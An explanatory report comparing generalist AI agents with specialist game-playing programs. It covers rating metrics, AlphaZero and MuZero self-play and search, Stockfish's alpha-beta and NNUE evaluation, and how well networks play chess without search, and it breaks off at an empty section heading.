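# Generalist agents versus specialist game-playing and control systems

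## What counts as a specialist, a generalist and a general method

Game-playing and control systems are computer programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a move in chess, a button press in a video game or a turn of a robot's joint. Most of the strongest do only one job. Stockfish, a free chess program (or "engine"), cannot play draughts. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 but could only play Go. Large language models such as GPT and Claude come from a different tradition, and a single model can write essays, fix software, answer tax questions and play chess. People disagree about whether such models must eventually overtake the dedicated programs, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the word "general" to mean three different things.

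### How a program chooses its actions

Every such program needs a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training means adjusting these weights. A policy often gives probabilities for several actions instead of a single choice. In chess, for example, it might give 60% to a pawn push and 25% to a knight move.

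Many systems also have a value function, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given position. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the design that chess programs have followed since Alan Turing's day, in which a search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores each position the search reaches. "Evaluation function" is an older name for a value function.

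In reinforcement learning the system acts, receives a reward (points in a video game, +1 for a win at chess and −1 for a loss), and adjusts its weights so that actions which led to more reward become likelier. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, give the standard definitions. The return from time t is the sum of all later rewards R, each shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

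G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The value of a state is the average return from following the policy from that state onward. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, a common setting for Atari games, a point scored 100 steps later counts for about three quarters as much as a point scored immediately.

Imitation learning trains a system on recordings of an expert, without rewards. The system adjusts its weights until it predicts what the expert did in each situation. This method requires an expert, and nothing in the training pushes the system to find moves the expert never played.

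A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of an image, or anything else a programmer can turn into numbers. It predicts what comes next by weighing the earlier tokens by their relevance. Nearly all current language models are transformers trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which amounts to imitation learning with human writers as the experts. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and work through problems.

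### Three things that people call general

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) called the algorithm "general" in the title of their paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The word is partly justified, because they used the same network design and settings for all three games, except for one noise setting that they scaled to the usual number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network for each game.

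Later systems widened the range of games but still trained separately on each one. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) present in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, does not need the rules because it learns its own model of how the game unfolds. Each training run used 40 of Google's AI chips for an Atari game and 1,016 for a board game. DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), handled more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration, from simulated robots to the building game Minecraft. The paper lists learning a single model across all those domains as future research. As Hessel and colleagues write of this family of systems, the learning algorithm is general, "but each solution is not".

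DeepMind's Gato uses one set of weights to chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from the much more common practice of reusing a design and its settings across tasks with different weights for each.

A language model can take on an unfamiliar task from a description, which Gato mostly could not. When Reed and colleagues tried Gato on four tasks kept out of its training, a demonstration would not fit into the network's short working memory, so they had to fine-tune it, training the existing weights further on examples of the new task. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 language models at chess using written instructions, with no retraining. Although the models could take on the task this way, most could not reliably beat an opponent that moved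 at random.

In this report, a specialist is a system whose trained weights or code serve one task or a small family of tasks. A generalist is a single system that handles many unrelated tasks with one set of weights. Some generalists, but not all, can take new tasks from instructions. A general method is a learning recipe that works on many tasks but produces a new specialist each time someone runs it. For example, AlphaZero's learning recipe is a general method, but the chess player it produces is as much a specialist as Stockfish.

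Much writing on the subject blurs these categories. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, a 2025 announcement of a contest between AI models, sets "specialized engines like Stockfish" beside "general game playing AI models like AlphaZero". The next sentence says language models play less well because they weren't built to specialise in any game, which groups AlphaZero with the specialists.

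Confusing general methods with generalist agents lets people cite the same chess network, AlphaZero, for opposite conclusions. Someone who believes that generality wins can point to its defeat of Stockfish in 2017, and someone who believes the opposite can point to its superiority over language models. The 2017 match showed that a network that learned by a general method could beat a program full of handcrafted chess knowledge. It didn't test whether a network that also writes essays can beat one that only plays chess, because both contestants only played chess. Reed and colleagues pass quickly over this distinction. They motivate Gato partly by observing that generic models have tended to overtake specialised ones eventually. That history is largely about methods, so the case for using one network for everything needs a further argument.

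### Three hard cases

Hessel and colleagues trained a single network on 57 Atari games at once. The network received no label for the game and had to identify it from the screen. It is a specialist, though a broad one. The games differ a good deal, and 57 is a lot for a "small family", but they all come from one console, with one kind of picture and one joystick, and the network can do nothing outside them. Reed and colleagues use "specialist" in the same way. They trained a network of Gato's design on 51 Atari games and nothing else, called it a specialist, and found that it beat the average human on 44 games, compared with 23 for Gato. That comparison would be pointless if the Atari-only network counted as a generalist. The boundary is still a matter of degree, and it depends more on how unrelated the tasks are than on how many there are.

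Whether a language model fine-tuned only on chess games counts as a specialist depends on what it can still do, not on the model it came from. Further training on one task can severely damage a network's skill at others. The model is a specialist if it now produces chess moves and little else of use, but it remains a generalist if it still writes essays and repairs code as before. A chess score cannot distinguish these cases, so a tester has to try the other tasks as well.

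The last case is a language model that calls a chess engine. A model always plays a game through a harness, the software that shows it the position and passes its moves on. The harness that Kolasani and colleagues built gives the model three actions: look at the board, list the legal moves, and make a move. None of these actions shows which moves are good. If a fourth action let it ask Stockfish for a move, the same model would play superb chess. The combined system would be a useful generalist, but its skill at chess would come from Stockfish, so its results would be poor evidence of what general training can teach a network. Any claim about a generalist's play therefore needs a description of the harness.

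### Elo ratings

Two yardsticks recur in comparisons of these systems. For games between two players it is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players a and b have ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score of a is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Let b stand 400 points above a. The exponent is then 1, and E = 1/11, or about 0.09. In 100 games the weaker player should collect some nine points, whether from nine wins or from eighteen draws. At a gap of 800 points E drops to 1/101. A match of 30 games will then more often than not end 30–0, which shows who is better but hardly by how much.

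Only the difference between the ratings enters the formula. Adding 500 to every rating in a group of players leaves every prediction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and each pool of players sets its own. The chess site Lichess starts newcomers at 1500, and its median rating stays close to that figure. Lichess advises that ratings from different servers cannot be compared directly. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses Elo for tournament players, while the site chess.com uses a later system, Glicko, and Lichess uses Glicko-2. Engine lists rate programs from games against other programs, on set hardware with set thinking times. If an engine has 3,600 on such a list and a grandmaster has 2,600 from FIDE, the difference of 1,000 cannot be used to predict the result of a game between them, because no games connect the two pools.

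Adding a constant to one scale would not be enough to align it with the other, because the spacing between ratings can also differ. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish. The formula converts that score of 0.64 into a gap of only 100 points. Draws are common in high-level chess, and they compress the ratings compared with those in shogi or Go.

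Ratings from different player pools can be compared through a chain of common opponents. Kolasani and colleagues had language models play Dragon, an engine with adjustable skill levels. Its lowest level corresponds to a chess.com rating of roughly 250, and each further level adds about 125. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 758 at its low reasoning setting, which is an indirect estimate of where it would stand among chess.com's players. Subtracting that rating from Stockfish's rating on an engine list would give a meaningless number, even though nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

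### Human-normalised scores

Atari games have no opponent to rate against, and their points are not comparable: a decent score at Breakout is 30, at Alien 7,000. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play is 0 and a reference human is 1, or 100%:

normalised score = (agent − random)/(human − random)

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that in Breakout, random play scores 1.72 points, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864. MuZero's normalised score is therefore (864 − 1.72)/(30.47 − 1.72) = 29.99, or 2,999%. The human score is a particular benchmark and may well be lower than what people can achieve, a weakness that Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Agent57*.

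Combining 57 such scores into one number can mislead, because each score is divided by the human's margin over random play, and a small margin can make the score very large. At Double Dunk, a basketball game, the tester finished barely two points better than random, so MuZero's lead of about 40 points over the tester became a score of 1,976%. Over all 57 games, MuZero's mean is 4,999% and its median 2,041%. Three games (Time Pilot, Assault and Krull) contribute more than a quarter of the total behind that mean. Without them, the mean drops to about 3,770%, while the median drops only to about 1,880%. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made Atari a standard test, reported an earlier case in which one learning method looked far superior on average entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon.

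The median resists such outliers, but it doesn't reflect how badly a system does on its worst games. MuZero's median would still be 2,041% if it had scored nothing on the 28 games below the middle one. It scored 0% at Montezuma's Revenge and −101% at Skiing, where it did worse than random play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that developers can also raise a median by tuning their settings for the games nearest to it. Badia and colleagues prefer to cap every game at 100% before averaging, so that a very high score on one game cannot offset failure on another. MuZero beats their own system, Agent57, on the uncapped mean and median, but Agent57 has the higher capped mean. Agent57 scores 100% because it passed the human benchmark on all 57 games, while MuZero, which passed it on 51, scores 90%.

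## How self-play and search make specialists strong

AlphaZero started with random weights, the rules of chess and no human games to learn from, so it had to generate its own examples of good play. It did this with a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead and a search that checks those evaluations by looking ahead. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network can learn from it, and a better network then improves the search. Four hours into its training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, which programmers had been refining for years.

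### The network and the search

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position and θ stands for the weights. The policy output p gives each move a probability. The value output v, between −1 and +1, predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. For chess the input is a stack of 119 grids of eight by eight squares. They record where each kind of piece stands, where it stood over the previous seven positions, and details such as castling rights. The policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves (64 squares to move from, 73 ways of moving), and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.

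AlphaZero uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it has considered. Each simulation adds one position to the tree. It starts at the root and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain, which the network then evaluates. The program adds one to the visit count of every move along the path and uses the network's evaluation to update each move's average value. Older programs of this type evaluated positions by playing random games to the end, hence the name "Monte Carlo", but AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead. During training it ran 800 simulations for every move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

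A selection rule decides which moves count as promising. At each position s in the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search reached through this move. P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move before the search. N(s,a) counts the visits to the move, N(s) counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so no move with a reasonable probability is neglected for long. In MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, Schrittwieser and colleagues let c rise with the number of visits, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800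 simulations.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations on a position with three candidate moves. Values here run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and c is 1.25, so c√N(s) is 12.5.

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn push | 0.60 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.106 | 0.626 |
| Knight move | 0.30 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.650 |

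The next simulation goes to the rook sacrifice, even though it has the lowest probability and the lowest average. If it reaches a position where the enemy king has no shelter, and the network scores that position at 0.90, the sacrifice's average rises to 0.50 and its total to about 0.71, so the search tries it again immediately. If the new position scored 0.10 instead, the average would drop to 0.34 and the total to 0.55, and the search would try the knight move next. The search can check an unlikely move with a few simulations, and it runs more only if the move scores well.

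After 800 simulations, the sacrifice might have 600 visits, the pawn push 150 and the knight move 50. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In training, it picks a move at random in proportion to the visits and adds noise to the network's probabilities at the root, so that its games vary.

### How the search teaches the network

The visit shares in this example are 75%, 19% and 6%, whereas the network had given the same moves 10%, 60% and 30%. Training adjusts the weights so that next time the network's first guess lies closer to what the search found. For every position the program stores the visit shares, π, and the final result of the game, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. It then reduces the loss

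l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises the network for predicting the wrong result, the second for giving low probability to moves that the search visited often, and the third for having large weights. The c in the third term is a different constant from the one in the selection rule. In the example, the second term is about 1.90. It would fall to its minimum, 0.70, if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly.

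The updated network then guides the search in the next games. Because its first guesses are better, the search spends fewer of its 800 simulations on poor moves and finds moves the previous search missed, which gives the network a better training target. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, a new network replaced the old one only after winning 55% of the games between them. For AlphaZero, Silver's team dropped that test and updated a single network continually.

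The loop depends on the search playing better than the network that guides it. It should, because the network alone evaluates only the current position, while the search applies the same network to hundreds of later positions, after some of the consequences have played out and a piece has been lost or a king has come under attack. If a line reaches the end of the game, the exact result under the rules replaces the network's estimate. Learning has to begin with these results, since a random network's value estimates are uninformative. Knowledge of finished games then spreads backwards to earlier positions. Averaging the network's estimates also helps, because its errors at different positions partly cancel.

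Self-play and search don't guarantee a better move in every position. If the network misjudges a class of positions, the search will make the same error, and an opponent with the same weights is unlikely to exploit it. This helps explain how attackers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs. On average, though, the gain from search is easy to measure. Schrittwieser's team took networks from different stages of MuZero's training and had each play with different amounts of search. In Go, longer searches made play much stronger at every stage. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the gain was smaller but also appeared at every stage.

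The MuZero researchers also tested whether learning from search beats learning without it. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's training target with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without looking ahead. On Ms. Pac-Man, the altered system learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. MuZero learned to play the game well even with a very shallow search of six simulations per move, fewer than the eight available actions. The experiment covered only one game, but its results fit the explanation above.

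### The matches of 2017

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips (TPUs), which generated the self-play games, and 64 second-generation TPUs, which adjusted the weights. Training took hours only because the chips ran in parallel; a single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games alone. After training, each network played 100 games against a leading program.

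| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

Under the Elo formula, the shogi result corresponds to a rating gap of about 400 points and the Go result to about 70. The Go opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind had trained the strongest version for far longer, so the match did not show that AlphaZero was the best Go program. In chess, 25 of AlphaZero's 28 wins came with the white pieces.

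Chess programmers disputed the conditions of the Stockfish match. Both sides had a fixed one minute per move, whereas engines normally vary how long they spend on each move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed. It searched 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute, so this memory would have filled up early in each move. It also played without the book of prepared openings that engines often use in competition. Nobody could say how its 64 threads compared with AlphaZero's four TPUs.

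The complaint about openings is the weakest of these. Silver and colleagues also ran 100-game matches from each of the 12 most popular human openings, and AlphaZero won those convincingly too. DeepMind answered the other complaints with a longer match, published in *Science* in December 2018. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had more memory than in the original match. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. The original conditions may well have inflated the margin, but AlphaZero was the stronger player.

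The chess result was more surprising than the Go result. Plaat explains that nobody had found hand-written rules that judged Go positions well, so there were few good alternatives to learning. In chess, such rules had worked for decades. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which used them, while examining only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's nearly 900 times as many. It could win with so few because its network directed the search to the few lines that mattered.

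### MuZero learns its own model of the game

AlphaZero's search needs a simulator. To look three moves ahead, it must know exactly what the board will look like after three moves. That is easy to program for chess and hard for a video game or a robot, where the rules are complicated or unknown. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model made up of three functions:

- a representation function, which turns recent observations (board positions or screen images) into a list of numbers, the hidden state;
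- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state;
- a prediction function, which gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

The search works much as before, except that it moves through hidden states instead of real future positions. To train the model, the program feeds the first moment of a stretch of recorded play to the representation function, then applies the dynamics function to the next five actions taken. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted policy with the search's choice at that point, and the predicted value with the eventual outcome.

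MuZero's hidden state only has to contain what helps to predict those three quantities, so it doesn't need to resemble the board or the screen. An earlier approach tried to predict every pixel of future screens, which uses most of a network's capacity on details that don't affect play.

In chess and shogi, MuZero matched AlphaZero, and in Go it did slightly better with a smaller network for each evaluation. Its learned model also worked as well as a perfect simulator in ten-second searches in Go, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe this as play without knowledge of the rules, which is nearly right, but the program still received a list of legal moves for the actual board position, and its designers chose how to encode moves for each game. The method also doesn't directly handle poker, where players can't see each other's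 cards.

### Atari: MuZero and Agent57

On the 57 Atari games, MuZero raised the record median from 1,921% to 2,041% of the human score, and it beat the previous record holder, R2D2, on 42 of them. Search contributed less here than in Go. MuZero used 50 simulations per move. Doubling that helped slightly, but going beyond about 100 didn't help further, perhaps because a learned model of a video game is less accurate than one of Go. The trained network played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy directly, so the main benefit of search seems to have come during training.

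Agent57, which DeepMind presented a few months later, doesn't use search. Badia and colleagues built it for games where ordinary reinforcement learning fails. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so an agent that starts by acting at random has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the penalty for missed gates arrives only at the end of the run. Agent57 therefore receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It also learns a family of policies, some more exploratory than others and some that look further into the future, and a controller chooses among them based on which have been scoring well.

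The difference between MuZero and Agent57 shows in the hardest games. In Skiing, where scores are negative, the human tester scored −4,337, MuZero −29,968 and Agent57 −4,203, slightly better than the human. In Solaris, a space game, the human scored 12,327, MuZero 57 and Agent57 44,200. Over the whole suite, Agent57's human-normalized score has a mean of about 4,760% and a median of about 1,930%.

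To get there, Agent57 played 90 billion frames of each game, which is 47 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. MuZero's 20 billion frames come to more than ten years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, a 2022 paper about MEME, a successor that needs fewer frames, reports that after one billion frames of Alien, Agent57 had reached only 3,094 points, less than half the human score, while MEME had reached 83,683. Agent57 eventually reached about 253,000. Like MuZero, it learned each game separately.

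### Stockfish's route

Stockfish comes from a much older tradition. Its search uses the minimax principle, which is to assume that each side will choose the move that is best for itself, and to work back from the end of each line to find the best move now. Examining every line is impractical because a typical chess position offers around 30 moves, so looking eight moves ahead, counting both sides, would mean about 656 billion final positions.

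Alpha-beta pruning removes most of that work without changing the answer. Suppose a program playing White has fully examined one move and found it worth half a pawn. It then considers a second move, and the first reply it tries wins a bishop for Black. Black may have an even better reply, but White already has no reason to play the second move, so the program can skip the remaining replies. If it always tries the best moves first, it examines about 1.6 million positions instead of 656 billion. Much of an engine's code therefore goes into guessing which moves to try first.

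Stockfish also takes shortcuts that could in principle make it miss a strong move. It searches unpromising moves less deeply and forcing ones, such as checks, more deeply. Another shortcut is to calculate what would happen if it gave up its turn. If its position would still be excellent, it stops examining the line, because a real move should be at least as good. Programmers test such rules over huge numbers of games and keep those that make the engine win more often.

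For most of its history, Stockfish judged the position at the end of each line with a formula that added up features its developers had chosen and weighted, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The formula was crude but very fast. Silver and colleagues noted that neural networks had never competed with such formulas inside an alpha-beta search because the networks were too slow. They also suggested a deeper problem, that alpha-beta can carry a single large error back to the root because it picks out the highest and lowest values, whereas AlphaZero's search averages errors away.

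Stockfish solved the speed problem in 2020 by adopting the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), which came from shogi engines. Its large first layer adds up a set of numbers for each piece on its square. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the numbers for the old square and adds those for the new one, leaving the rest of the sum unchanged. The later layers are tiny. An ordinary processor can run such a network millions of times a second.

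Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that began in 2018, publicly rebuilt AlphaZero's method, running the self-play games on volunteers' computers. It beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading engine tournament, in 2019 and 2020. After Stockfish adopted NNUE, a neural evaluation function, Leela lost every final the two played. Alpha-beta search and neural evaluation therefore work together, despite the risk from single large errors.

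The Stockfish and Leela teams then worked together on the data for training Stockfish 14's network, according to its 2021 release notes. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. The newest network was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which had been rescored by a strong Leela network, according to the Stockfish 19 announcement. Much of Stockfish's evaluation therefore comes indirectly from self-play. Hand-written evaluation was replaced because programmers could only reward the patterns they were able to describe. Stockfish kept its hand-built search because a single tactical oversight can lose a game, and checking an enormous number of lines is a good way to avoid one.

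Chess engines still trade the quality of each evaluation against the number of evaluations per second. Leela runs a large network on a graphics card and examines comparatively few positions, while Stockfish runs a small network and examines a great many. Stockfish's developers recently moved it some way towards better evaluations by giving its network extra inputs about which pieces threaten which. The engine tester Pohl, in *Stockfish TI is coming*, noted that these inputs at first slowed the program so much that it played worse in fast games. Once the developers had fixed that, the advantage from the inputs grew with longer thinking times, when lost speed matters less.

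### Where the best engines stand now

In its developers' tests, the current version, Stockfish 19, gains up to 44 Elo points on version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. A pair is one opening played twice with colours reversed. Engines tend to show larger gains against their own predecessors than against other engines. According to the notes for Stockfish 18, that version could search over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, seven times the speed of the machine that faced AlphaZero.

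Independent rating lists put several chess engines very close together. CCRL, a volunteer group that rates engines, began testing Stockfish 19 in September 2026, but that month's figures in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) still cover version 18. On the list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, Reckless has 4,101 points, Stockfish 18 has 4,093, and Leela Chess Zero 0.32.1, its current release, has 4,080 on a budget graphics card. The margins of error are 8 or 9 points for the first two and 21 for Leela, so their order is uncertain, and a faster card would probably help Leela. For standard chess, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3,612 on a single processor core. Stockfish's ratings on the two lists can't be compared because each list rates a separate pool of engines.

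Leela has slipped a little in tournaments, finishing third in the top division of the engine championship in 2026 and missing the final. The 2017 version of AlphaZero would very probably lose to all these programs. It beat Stockfish 8 by only about 100 rating points, and Stockfish 14 was already at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7, from early 2016.

Engines still get stronger with more thinking time, but the Elo gain per doubling is not fixed. It shrinks as searches get longer, partly because more games between strong engines end in draws. The notes for Stockfish 17 allow a rough estimate of the gain. Version 17 could match the quality of version 14's analysis in about a sixth of the time, so the improvements between them were equivalent to about 2.6 doublings. Version 17 alone added up to 46 Elo points over version 16. Dividing 46 by 2.6 gives about 18 points per doubling, but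 the true figure is probably a good deal higher because versions 15 and 16 also brought improvements. A direct measurement would pit one version against itself with twice the time, and the result would still depend on the initial time limit.

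## How well engines play without search

The networks of AlphaZero and Leela rank the moves before any search begins, so a program can play the top-ranked move without searching. Testing an engine this way helps measure how much of its strength comes from the trained weights and how much the search adds.

### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to compress Stockfish's search into a transformer. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 analyse each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. This produced 15.3 billion moves, each labelled with an estimated chance of winning. "Amortized" in the title means that the computation for search is done in advance, during training, so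 that each later decision needs little computation.

The largest network has 270 million weights. It takes a text description of the board and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances between 0 and 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the one with the highest average winning chance. The network solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, where a solution required the whole winning sequence. Memorisation can't account for the results, because only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had occurred in training, and only about 15% of the positions in a fresh set of games had, mostly in the opening.

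On Lichess the network earned a rating of 2895 at blitz, a fast form of chess, when it played only humans. Against other programs its rating was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the difference:

- Humans usually resign lost positions, while programs play on, and the network is bad at finishing. When several moves all fall in the top band, it may drift from one winning plan to another and let the win slip.
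- People on Lichess rarely play programs, so ratings from the two pools may not line up.
- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

They did not work out how much each contributes. They tried to fix the first problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, so the player used search in those positions.

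Ruoss and colleagues call the higher rating grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for any network of this kind, with good reason. Apart from online blitz, the only recorded games against humans are a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time limits used in grandmaster tournaments.

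A tournament in which all the programs played one another gives a cleaner measure of how much search adds, because every rating comes from the same pool of players.

| Player | One evaluation per position | One evaluation per legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss's largest network | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | – | – | 2711 |

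AlphaZero and Leela searched with only 400 simulations per move, half the number AlphaZero used in training. Search still raised AlphaZero 478 points and Leela 440 points above the better of each engine's two searchless versions. A 440-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 93%.

The network trained on Stockfish's labels finished 412 points below the Stockfish that produced them. It failed 4.6% of the puzzles, compared with 0.2% for Stockfish. A bigger network would narrow the gap, but each doubling in size was already adding less. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, or about 60 per doubling, and the next doubling added 40. At 40 points each, closing the gap would take ten more doublings, to a network of nearly 280 billion weights. Training on an engine's labels also does little to make a network stronger than that engine.

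### Chessformer and Leela's transformers

Leela's earlier networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring squares. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argue in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this design suits Go better than chess, where a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite corner. A transformer can connect any two squares in a single layer.

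*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) adapts the transformer to the chessboard. Each of the 64 squares is a token, and an added component uses the whole position to adjust how strongly each square draws on every other. For a rook's square, it might favour the squares a rook's move away. The network learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself with search, so its policy imitates the share of visits the search gave each move.

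Chessformer, which has 191 million weights, is rated 2374 with one evaluation per position and 2466 when it evaluates every legal move. These ratings come from a separate tournament, but Monroe and colleagues anchored the scale by assigning Ruoss's network its earlier rating of 2299. The single-evaluation version is 75 points stronger than Ruoss's network and uses about a fifty-sixth of the computation per move. A convolutional Leela network of similar size is rated 2096 and 2168 under the same two methods. A design that fits the game therefore adds considerable strength, although the best searchless rating is still well below the 2711 of the Stockfish that labelled Ruoss's data.

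The better network also improves the full engine. In 2,000-game matches at each of three time limits, Leela with Chessformer beat Leela with the convolutional network by over 100 points. The Chessformer version also won a knockout cup and two other events ahead of Stockfish. These events are shorter than the championship final, which Stockfish has kept winning.

Miłosz and colleagues thought that imitating a search might be the wrong training for a network that has to play without one. The search's visit counts indicate which moves deserve examination, which is slightly different from which move to play without examining any. The training games also contain the positions that a searching player reaches, and a weaker player without search reaches different ones. They therefore had Chessformer play against itself without search and adjusted it according to the results. The best version gained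 about 17 ± 8 points, but the true gain is probably smaller because this version was the best of many they tried. Training lasted only 2,000 steps, so a longer run might do better.

Two of their other measurements say more about what a single evaluation can do. A version they trained only on puzzles solved 96.8% of a 100,000-puzzle set, up from 93.9%, but it lost 258 rating points in ordinary play. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for playing strength. They also tested the original Chessformer on positions with a forced checkmate:

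| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer mates require more correct moves, so some decline in the solve rate is inevitable, but the first move also becomes harder to find. The correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four, so dividing the network's solve rate for mates in five (58.0%) by its rate for mates in four (77.2%) suggests that it finds that move about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for the first move of a mate in two. The estimate is rough because the puzzles differ between sets. A search can solve such positions by following the checks to the end.

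### A language model with and without search

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a model with the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models. Its 2.7 billion weights started from random values and were trained only on text records of chess, Fischer Random chess, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, MAV writes out the new position, lists the legal moves with an estimated value for each, and names the best one. It therefore serves as a rules simulator, a value function and a policy.

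For external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls MAV to evaluate each new position. In chess, the program doesn't need a rules engine because MAV also supplies the positions and legal moves. MAV gets the new position right at least 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated boards.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
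| None | 2923 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3088 | 1.9 minutes |
| 500 | 3131 | 3.1 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 6.3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 12.2 minutes |

External search added between 65 and 286 points. Stockfish at full strength, with two seconds per move, was rated 3474. Schultz and colleagues warn that their ratings are based on a list for blitz chess, which MAV with search is far too slow to play. On the same scale, Ruoss's network is rated 2926, over 600 points higher than in its own tournament and almost exactly the same as MAV without search. The differences between ratings in the table are more reliable than the ratings themselves.

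MAV gained less from 500 simulations than AlphaZero and Leela did from 400, though the different scales may account for some of that. To save time, MAV also started simulations in batches of 16, so each began without the results of the others in its batch. Schultz and colleagues found that smaller batches worked better.

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV further on search trees written out as text. In a single output, the model writes down some candidate moves, the positions they lead to and the values of the replies, then chooses a move. In one position, MAV's first choice was a move to d6. After writing out the three most promising lines one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Its playing rating rose with the size of the tree, up to four candidates per position and a depth of two. Schultz and colleagues plot this gain against the length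 of the text but give no figure for it. They also stopped these games once either side had a decisive advantage, so the curve isn't directly comparable with the table above.

### Look-ahead inside a single evaluation

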